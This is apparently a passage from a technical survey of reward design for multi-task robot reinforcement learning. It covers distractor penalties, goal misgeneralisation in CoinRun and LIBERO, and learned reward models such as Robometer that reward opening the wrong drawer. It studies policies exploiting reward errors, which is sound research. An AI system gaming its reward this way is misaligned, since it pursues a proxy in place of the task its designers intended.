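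Rescaling also doesn't correct errors in the reward. If hovering above a bell earns the same return as ringing it, the two returns are still equal after PopArt subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Rescaling may even make the error matter more. Without it, a faulty task with small rewards might have little influence on a shared network, but with it the agent would learn the faulty task about as thoroughly as the others.

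### Reporting reward or success rate

Most papers on Meta-World report success rates. *Curriculum-based Asymmetric Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye et al., 2022) argues for reporting the reward on each task instead. Success rates are often zero on hard tasks, which makes it difficult to compare how hard those tasks are to learn. Earlier papers had also published only averages over all tasks.

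The raw rewards that Huang and colleagues report are hard to interpret. On the ten-task benchmark, their method averaged 47,235 on pick-and-place and −50 on reaching. If rewards were averaged over the ten tasks, pick-and-place alone would make up 71% of the total. They avoid this by comparing methods on each task separately, and their method came first on six of the ten.

Counting wins can also mislead, because a method can have the best score on a task without completing it. In the fifty-task experiment, the paper's method had the best score on pick-and-place, at −23. V2 rewards are never negative, so the scores appear to use V1 rewards, which reach about 1,200 per step on success. The winning policy therefore probably placed the object rarely, if ever. The method scored below zero on 31 of the 50 tasks.

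When two policies both have a success rate of zero, reward can still show which is closer to working, so it is useful to someone who is still developing a method. The success rate is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the robot can do the task. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues report both.

Another option is to normalise the returns before averaging them. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) does this because HumanoidBench sets its success score at 12,000 for one reaching task and 700 for walking. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the formula

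$$s_i=1000\times\text{clip}\left(\frac{R_i-L_i}{H_i-L_i},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's return on task $i$, $L_i$ is a random policy's return and $H_i$ is an expert's. The clip function limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. This stops large rewards from dominating the average, but a normalised return still isn't a success rate. With the staged reward from the previous section, an arm that hovers at the goal earns 7 per step and an expert that places the object earns 10. If a random policy earns almost nothing, the hovering arm would score about 700 out of 1,000.

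An average success rate can hide failures on individual tasks, which are common in Meta-World. McLean and colleagues built a 25-task benchmark from 12 tasks that their agents had solved in the fifty-task experiment and 13 that they hadn't. The average also gives more weight to skills that appear in more tasks. Four of Meta-World's fifty tasks involve pressing a button, from the front or from above, with or without a wall, so button-pressing makes up 8% of the score.

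## Distractor objects: penalties, episode endings and ambiguous goals

Rewards for reaching, grasping and placing apply to the object the instruction asks for. Most scenes contain other objects, and the designer must decide what happens when the agent picks one of them. The environment can ignore the mistake, subtract reward, end the episode, or change so that the agent can no longer complete the task. The choice matters most for agents that don't yet understand their instructions, including every agent that starts training from scratch.

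### Penalties for touching the wrong object

Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent in simulated rooms. In the simplest task, the agent started at equal distances from two objects and received a single word, such as a shape, a colour or "larger". It got +1 for selecting the matching object and −1 for the other. The episode ended after either choice or after 300 steps. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, used a similar room with rewards of +10 and −10. The agent chose an object by bumping into it, so brushing against the wrong one on the way to the right one would have earned −10 and ended the episode.

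Reaching a wrong object doesn't have to end the episode. In *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment*, Sinha and colleagues (2018) placed an agent on a 10×10 grid with three to six objects. The agent received +1 for reaching the target, −0.5 for reaching any other object and −1 for hitting a wall, and the episode continued until it found the target or ran out of time.

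In *InstructRobot*, Cleveston, Santana and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to touch one of three coloured cubes on request. At first there was no penalty for touching a wrong cube, and the robot often touched several cubes. They then gave it a reward of 1.0 for each finger on the right cube and subtracted 0.1 for each finger on a wrong one, and it touched the wrong cubes less. They attribute the improvement to the penalty, but they had also rearranged the cubes and added the robot's joint positions to its observations, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The penalty was also mild, since a robot with one finger on the right cube and five on the wrong ones would still have earned 0.5 per step.

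Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, give a simulated arm a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds, with no extra penalty for going to the wrong object. If the instruction is "grasp the cube" and the arm goes to the red cube instead of the intended green one, a program acting as the instructor adds "actually, the green". A correction suits an ambiguous instruction better than a penalty would, because the agent had no way to know which object was meant.

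All these schemes need code that can read which object the robot touched, and a reward model that relies on video can misidentify that object.

### When guessing is worthwhile

Suppose a scene contains one target and $k$ distractors, and the agent can't tell them apart. The target gives a reward of 1, a distractor gives $-p$, and the first touch ends the episode. An agent that touches an object at random can expect

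$$\frac{1}{k+1}-\frac{k}{k+1}\,p=\frac{1-kp}{k+1}$$

An agent that touches nothing gets 0, so guessing is worthwhile only if $kp$ is below 1.

| Penalty $p$ | 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 3 distractors | 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.500 | +0.333 | +0.250 | +0.167 |
| 0.1 | +0.450 | +0.267 | +0.175 | +0.083 |
| 0.5 | +0.250 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.500 | −0.667 |

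With a penalty of 0.5, this agent does best by guessing when there is one distractor and touching nothing when there are three. A designer who uses the same penalty across a multi-task suite will therefore encourage guessing in some tasks and inaction in others, probably without meaning to.

The penalty in effect sets a confidence threshold. If the agent picks the right object with probability $q$, touching it is worthwhile when $q$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$, which is 1/3 for $p=0.5$. At that penalty, a blind guess is worthwhile with one distractor, where it is right half the time, but not with three, where it is right a quarter of the time. To give a blind guess zero expected reward in every scene, the designer would have to set $p=1/k$ separately for each, where $k$ is the number of distractors.

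An agent that refuses to guess, and so never touches anything, never finds out which object was right. GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, can teach this refusal quickly when touching a distractor is penalized. Suppose seven of eight attempts touch a distractor and get −0.5, while the eighth runs out of time and gets 0. The idle attempt has an advantage of +2.65, as large as a lone success would have in a group of failures. Without the penalty, all eight attempts would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them.

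In Hermann and colleagues' two-object room, a random choice earns 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Their agent learned nothing from this reward alone, even after millions of episodes. They attribute this to how rarely the agent received a reward, and it began to learn when they added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next image. Approaching an object also brought no expected gain, which may have contributed. Once an agent had learned to pick objects by description in a two-object room, it could do so among more distractors. Starting with two objects makes sense given the table, since an untrained agent facing three distractors would lose 0.5 per guess on average.

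The calculation changes if the episode continues after a mistake, as it does on Sinha and colleagues' grid. An agent that tries the objects in random order, without repeats, reaches $k/2$ distractors on average before the target. Ignoring walls and discounting, its expected return is $1-kp/2$, so searching is worthwhile as long as $kp$ is below 2. With three distractors and a penalty of 0.5, the expected return is +0.25, compared with −0.125 when the first touch ends the episode. With five distractors, the most their grid had, it would be −0.25 at the same penalty.

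In practice, an agent may learn neither strategy. The weakest agent on that grid succeeded in 10% of episodes and had an average reward of −2.9, much of it probably from hitting walls. It could have earned 0 by moving back and forth between two empty squares.

### Trying everything

If a wrong touch carries no penalty and the episode continues, an agent can touch every object in turn and succeed every time without understanding the instruction. Discounting still gives it some incentive to learn the words. Suppose each object takes 30 steps to reach, there are three distractors, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that goes straight to the target has a return of 0.74, while one that tries the objects in random order averages 0.50. Both succeed 100% of the time, so their success rates don't show which one has learned the words. The SIMA evaluations avoid this problem by failing an agent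 that touches a distractor or does something irrelevant first.

XLand 2.0, the successor to DeepMind's XLand, makes indiscriminate trial and error risky without penalizing it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that transform objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The task generator builds a chain of one to four such rules that produces the objects the goal requires. It then adds as many as ten distractor objects that play no part in the chain or the goal.

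The generator also adds dead-end rules, which can use up an object the agent needs and produce only distractors. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The team included dead-end rules in training to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could.

An agent that reaches a dead end loses the reward it could still have earned in that attempt. Attempts last between 10 and 40 seconds, and the agent gets reward for every frame in which the goal holds. If it could have reached the goal 10 seconds into a 40-second attempt, it loses 30 seconds of reward. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can avoid the same mistake on the next attempt. Because no reward is negative, an unsure agent always does at least as well by guessing as by standing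 still, though a wrong guess can earn it less than it would have earned by knowing what to do.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds this system on a two-dimensional grid that runs much faster. In one of its tasks, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the pair into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer complete the task in that attempt, because there is only one of each object.

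Nikulin and colleagues' four benchmarks run from trivial to high difficulty. As difficulty increases, the number of distractor objects falls from three to one, while the maximum number of dead-end rules rises from none to four. Distractor objects add little difficulty because no rule uses them, so picking one up wastes only a few steps. The default time limit is three times the number of squares (243 steps on a 9×9 grid), chosen so that an agent without memory couldn't try everything on each attempt.

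### Scenes that fit more than one goal

A penalty for touching a distractor has an effect only if the scene contains that distractor. Hermann and colleagues give the example of "pick the pink striped ladder" in a scene that also contains a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. An agent that ignored the word "striped" might choose the wrong ladder, and one that ignored "ladder" might choose the chair. But an agent could ignore "pink" and still choose correctly, because the scene has only one striped ladder. The colour would matter only in an episode with a second striped ladder, such as a blue one.

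Hill and colleagues tested what an agent learns when its training doesn't show whether a word refers to shape or colour. They taught it the made-up word "dax" using only black pencils, and it never saw another pencil or another black object. They then asked for a dax and offered a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words preferred the black fork, whether or not they had learned eight shape words as well. Agents that had learned twenty shape words and no colours preferred the pencil. Both choices were consistent with the training, which hadn't given "dax" a single meaning. The result matters for multi-task training because the other tasks determined how the agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

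### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when an agent settles on an interpretation of its goal that the designer didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it as a failure in which an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal. They suggest that this requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

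Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

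An agent that ignores the coin will run into it fairly often anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that only moved right, with random jumps up and down, got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, 59% might suggest that the agent partly understood the goal.

More variation doesn't always help so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if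 the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than color.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere, and it could observe these rewards. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept receiving negative rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

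They also turned the agent's view upside down in the same world, and the agent got stuck. They count this as a capability failure because the agent no longer did anything coherent.

One way to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification is to score the bad episode with the training reward. The CoastRunners boat earned a high score while circling the lagoon, so its reward was misspecified, and a better reward function would have fixed the problem. In the spheres task, the agent that followed the wrong bot earned a negative reward, so the reward function correctly penalised that behaviour. Training had never included an unreliable bot, and a better reward function would not have fixed that.

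The usual training objective is an average, so it may barely penalize this kind of error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that a policy with the wrong goal is close to optimal if situations that separate the two goals are rare in training. For instance, if one training scene in 200 contains the crucial distractor, a policy that fails only there loses 0.5% of its average success. The paper studies training methods that search for scenes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. A scene's regret does not depend on how often the scene appears. The paper finds the approach promising, but it can help only if the scene generator can produce the crucial scene.

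### Scenes that give away the task in LIBERO

Robot benchmarks with a fixed set of scenes can have the same gap. Most policies in the following studies learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but their training scenes leave the goal just as ambiguous.

In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on LIBERO received images but no instructions. In three of the benchmark's suites, each scene has only one task, so the image is enough to identify it. The Goal suite uses one scene for ten tasks, so identifying the task there requires the instruction.

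Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, trained a small model with 90 million parameters and no language encoder. It can tell the tasks in the Goal suite apart because it receives an arbitrary code for each one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Suite | Images only (*LangForce*) | Images and instruction (*LangForce*) | Images and task code (Jiang and colleagues) | Best reported result (Jiang and colleagues) |
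|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 98.8 |

Without instructions, the score on the Goal suite is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random and doing it well. With only a task code, the small model comes within a percentage point of the best reported result on every suite except Long. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each suite and reported the checkpoint that did best on the test. Those checkpoints averaged 97.6%, while the final ones averaged 95.1%. The comparison excludes policies that were further trained by reinforcement learning, since the small model learned only by imitation.

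Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high LIBERO score isn't enough to show general ability, although a policy with a high score may still have it. The shortcut doesn't work on RoboCasa, where the small model scored 18.8% and the best reported result is 79.2%.

A distractor object tests whether a policy understands the instruction only if a different instruction would ask for that object, so adding clutter to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it a test of language. On RoboTwin 2.0, the small model succeeded in 60.4% of episodes at clean tables and 59.4% in scenes with distractor objects and varied backgrounds and lighting. It had trained on both kinds of scene.

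*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects or changed the task in LIBERO, and policies that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. The exception was π0.5, a newer VLA, which still succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite after the objects had moved.

Some of the failures suggest that the policies were repeating a familiar movement. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the salad dressing for a tin of alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the policy reached for the empty spot. It also picked up the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. A policy should presumably do nothing when an instruction is impossible or meaningless, but the training demonstrations contained no examples of that.

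A robot can score at or near zero on LIBERO-PRO without having learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues traced some near-zero scores to faulty tasks. Jiang and colleagues add that the altered scenes lie outside the training data, so a lower score may reflect weak generalisation. A robot that reaches for where a bowl used to be may have learned to go to that location, or it may just be bad at locating bowls.

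A clearer test keeps the familiar scene and changes only the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces such a benchmark, LIBERO-CF. All the models tested did poorly on the new instructions and tended to carry out the task they had learned in that scene. This looks much more like goal misgeneralisation, because the robot competently performs a task other than the one it was given.

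The same paper tries to correct this without retraining, by combining the policy's actions with those of a second policy that receives no instruction. The problem has persisted. In November 2026, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reported that π0.5 averaged 15.5% on one score and 6.5% on another across LIBERO-CF tasks. Three correction methods raised the lower score to at most 10.8%.

Reinforcement learning on the same scenes probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If a scene always comes with the same task, a policy that ignores the instruction can earn as much reward as one that follows it. In the Goal suite, a policy that ignored the instruction would lose about nine tenths of the reward. Designers could create the same incentive in the other suites by giving each scene several instructions, so that every object is the target in some episodes and a distractor in others.

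## Learned reward models that pay for acting on the wrong object

The distractor penalties in the previous section need task-specific code to identify which object the robot touched. A learned reward model needs only the instruction and images of the episode, so one network can score any task that a camera can record and a sentence can describe. This makes it attractive for training on many tasks, but it has to infer from the images which object moved and whether the instruction asked for that one.

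### From camera frames to a reward

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several kinds of reward model output, including a probability of success predicted from a single image, a percentage of progress estimated from a video, and a comparison of two trajectories.

Two models from 2026 appear in much of the recent work. Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, is a vision-language model that returns both a progress estimate and a probability of success. When Luo and colleagues used it as a reward, they gave it eight evenly spaced frames from each episode and the sentence "open the middle drawer". The probability of success at the last frame became the reward for the whole episode. RoboReward-8B, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, grades an episode from 1 to 5. It spreads its probability over the five grades, and the reward is the expected grade $\mathbb{E}[s]$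 on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]-1}{4}$$

If the model puts 80% on grade 5 and 20% on grade 4, the expected grade is 4.8 and the reward is 0.95.

SIMA 2 uses Gemini's ratings in the same way when it practises on its own. Gemini also proposes the tasks, and the rated attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. SIMA 2 can therefore practise in games for which nobody has written success checks.

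Hand-written rewards for physical robots are often crude. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give the example of detecting that an object has reached its place by tracking coloured pixels in part of an image. A learned model is easier to apply to a new task, but Wan and colleagues note that its outputs are only as good as its generalisation beyond its training data. They add that a model used to rank finished policies needs good average accuracy, while one that supplies the training reward must have no exploitable region, because training searches for behaviour that scores well. Li and colleagues similarly note that a false acceptance ends one attempt early if the model only monitors a robot, but optimisation can amplify the same error if the model supplies the reward.

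### Opening the wrong drawer

According to Luo and colleagues, before people trust a reward model, they usually check whether it separates successes from failures and whether task success rises during training. Both were true in their experiments, but the policy also learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

The task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled that drawer out more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. Code determined these outcomes from the simulator, without using the reward model. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

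Each training run then used 5,040 episodes and one source of reward. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test episodes per policy.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
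| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in all five Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the five control runs. If the choice of reward made no difference, the probability of the two groups not overlapping would be 0.8% (2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five). Three further runs with each reward gave the same result.

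Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a quicker way to end the per-step penalty.

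Most of the new wrong-object failures came from episodes that had previously failed in some other way. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a second initial policy, already partly trained on learned rewards, and compared each test episode before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 episodes that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement, without revealing the increase in wrong-object failures.

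Success rates alone can make a learned reward look nearly as good as the simulator's. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports 60.69% success on the ManiSkill3 benchmark after training on the simulator's reward and 55.31% after training on the sum of three learned rewards. Luo and colleagues' drawer policies were about as close, at roughly 31% with the simulator's reward and 27% with Robometer, but they differed mostly in how they failed.

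The effect also carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the initial policy, three Robometer policies and three control policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with no further training and a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials, run in interleaved rounds. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after control training. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and control training has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much clearer than its size.

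### An accuracy of .850 that hides .539

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect model gets 1 and one that scores at random gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's episodes.

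Those episodes contained 424 failures. In 352 of them, the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer gave most of these low scores. Only 72 were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times.539+\frac{352}{424}\times.914\approx.850$$

Robometer distinguished successes from fumbled attempts very well (.914), but distinguished the middle drawer from the upper one little better than chance (.539). The overall figure would still have been about .76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success.

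Luo and colleagues tested how the instruction affected Robometer's scores by scoring the same frames with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for episodes that had opened the middle drawer fell from .679 to .012. With "open the top drawer", it rose to .747, while episodes that had opened the top drawer averaged .602. Robometer evidently used the part of the instruction about opening a drawer but didn't connect "top" to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

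### Why both outcomes grow together

The explanation starts from a common form of training, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose episodes fall into a few outcomes, and every episode with outcome $c$ earns the same reward $r_c$. If the initial policy produces outcome $c$ with probability $p_c$, training chooses new probabilities $q_c$ to maximise

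$$\sum_c q_c r_c-\beta\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

subject to the new probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, $r_c-\beta\ln(q_c/p_c)$ must be the same for every outcome. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one outcome to another would still raise the total. Solving for $q_c$ gives

$$q_c=\frac{p_c\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

Training therefore multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity $1/\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. As it increases from zero, the probability of an outcome changes at the rate

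$$\frac{d\ln q_c}{d(1/\beta)}=r_c-\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average, even if it scores below success.

On the drawer task, successes averaged .64, wrong-object failures .61 and the remaining failures about .18. The overall average was .32, so both of the first two should grow. At a strength of 1, the calculation is:

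| Outcome | Initial share | Reward | Share × exp(reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

At a strength of 2, successes would reach about 30% and wrong-object failures 23%, close to the 27% and 25% the researchers measured after training.

Rewards vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the 512 individual episodes and set its strength to match the measured gain in reward. For Robometer, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the completion reward, it predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Some error is expected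 because reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while real training also produces behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

Wrong-object failures can also replace successes if they receive most of the very highest scores. In a smaller experiment, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise patterns the policy started from. In two runs with GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so the success rate would have revealed the problem.

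### Stacking the wrong cube

The score for acting on the wrong object should sometimes be compared with the score for acting on the right one, rather than with the average over all episodes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. Stacking the decoy would therefore become more common only if it scored higher than a correct stack.

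Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had picked up there. Luo and colleagues used this preference to predict the results for three arrangements before training:

- With a near-red decoy in the preferred position, wrong-object stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks. They rose from 20% to 69% of episodes, while training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them.
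- With the same two cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged .73, and the rule predicted no increase. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero, and task success reached 88%.
- With the target back in the less favoured position and a decoy that was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue, the rule again predicted no increase, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube much lower. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 84%.

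In the second arrangement, stacks of the decoy still scored about .52, well above the overall average of .34. The comparison that works for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase there.

The same reward model thus produced a policy that usually stacked the wrong cube in one arrangement of the cubes and a policy that usually stacked the right one in another. A researcher who tested only the second arrangement would have had good reason to recommend Robometer.

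### A check before training

The rule needs only episodes from the initial policy, so a researcher can apply it before training. The researcher collects one set of episodes, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This check took 120 to 512 episodes in the experiments, about a tenth or less of one training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the episodes by watching the videos.

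The rule was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. They also scored videos of the physical robot's initial policy. Wrong-object failures averaged .59 and all trials averaged .10, so the check would have given a warning there too. In the drawer runs of the selector experiment, the gap between the wrong-object score and the average correlated at .80 with the measured change in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only .10.

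The check still requires someone to anticipate the relevant mistake and judge which outcomes compete, and the stacking task shows that a wrong judgement can reverse the prediction. Nine studies on two tasks are also limited evidence for a general rule.

When a reward model only accepts or rejects episodes, an outcome's average reward is its acceptance rate. SIMA 2's threshold of 50 out of 100 works this way. If the rule holds there, wrong-object episodes would become more common whenever Gemini accepts them at a higher rate than episodes overall, even if it rejects most of them. Nobody has published those acceptance rates.

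### Repairing the reward

Wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training less only slows the problem. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because the resulting score was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes.

Rewards learned from labels work much better. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer episodes labelled by the simulator, then used it as the reward for training that started from the second initial policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, while wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit to the classifier.

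Their other repair needs no labels. After each episode, the simulator restores the state at each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the instruction named the middle drawer but the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed. The average score fell from .61 to .19 for wrong-object failures, below the new overall average of .27, but only from .64 to .61 for successes.

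Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's completion measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done worst, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the physical robot, the three policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and success rates were nearly the same. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

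A simpler rule would give no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. The researchers tried this with a tolerance of 1 mm, and success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all the successes it could have learned from. A looser tolerance might have worked better, but someone would have to choose it for each task.

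Re-rendering can hide the robot's mistakes. If the robot knocks over a cup that the instruction doesn't mention, the simulator will stand it up again before Robometer receives the image. The method could also fail on an instruction like "clear the table", which names none of the objects that have to move. It works only for training in simulation, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot.

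The experiments cover two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the physical trials cover only the drawer task. Each policy learned a single task. In multi-task training, the same network would also have to open the top drawer on request. That might teach it to distinguish the drawers, but only if the reward also distinguishes them, and both reward models scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

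### Wrong-object credit in other reward models

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, tested more reward models for the same weakness. They recorded 500 simulated pick-and-place episodes in scenes with two objects and scored each video twice, first with the correct instruction and then with one that named the other object. The gripper never went near the other object, so an accurate model would assign no progress under the second instruction.

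Robometer's progress estimate rose 76% of the time in those mismatched videos. Another model, R²VLM, was worse by one measure, because its highest estimate under the wrong instruction was, on average, slightly above its final estimate under the right one. Both models tracked progress well when the instruction was correct, and Robometer would look excellent if tested only on those cases, where its estimates had a rank correlation of .983 with time.

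Hu and colleagues' own system, ARS, uses a general vision-language model without extra training. One copy of the model lists the events in the video, and a second copy checks selected frames to confirm or correct the list before estimating progress. Under the wrong instruction, ARS's estimate rose only 8% of the time. Using ARS to revise Robometer's estimates reduced Robometer's rate from 76% to about 9%. ARS needs the whole recording to estimate progress, and the researchers used it to select training data from recorded episodes. They haven't shown how reliable its scores remain when a policy trains to maximize them over thousands of episodes.

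Other designs write the concern about wrong objects into the scoring rule. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, score generated videos of robots. Their system describes each video before it reads the instruction, so that the instruction can't colour the description. If the robot acts on the wrong target, the task score can't exceed 0.2 out of 1. But the total also includes physical plausibility and image quality, so a flawless video of the wrong action could still earn

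$$0.7\times0.2+0.2\times1+0.1\times1=0.44$$

unless the system also judges the task to have failed, which sets the reward to zero. If most other videos earned close to zero, 0.44 would be well above average, and by the rule above, training would make such videos more common.

### How accurate would a judge have to be?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well 13 models judge whether a robot succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and RoboReward-8B scored 0.62. The five models built to detect robot failures all did worse than the general models they were based on.

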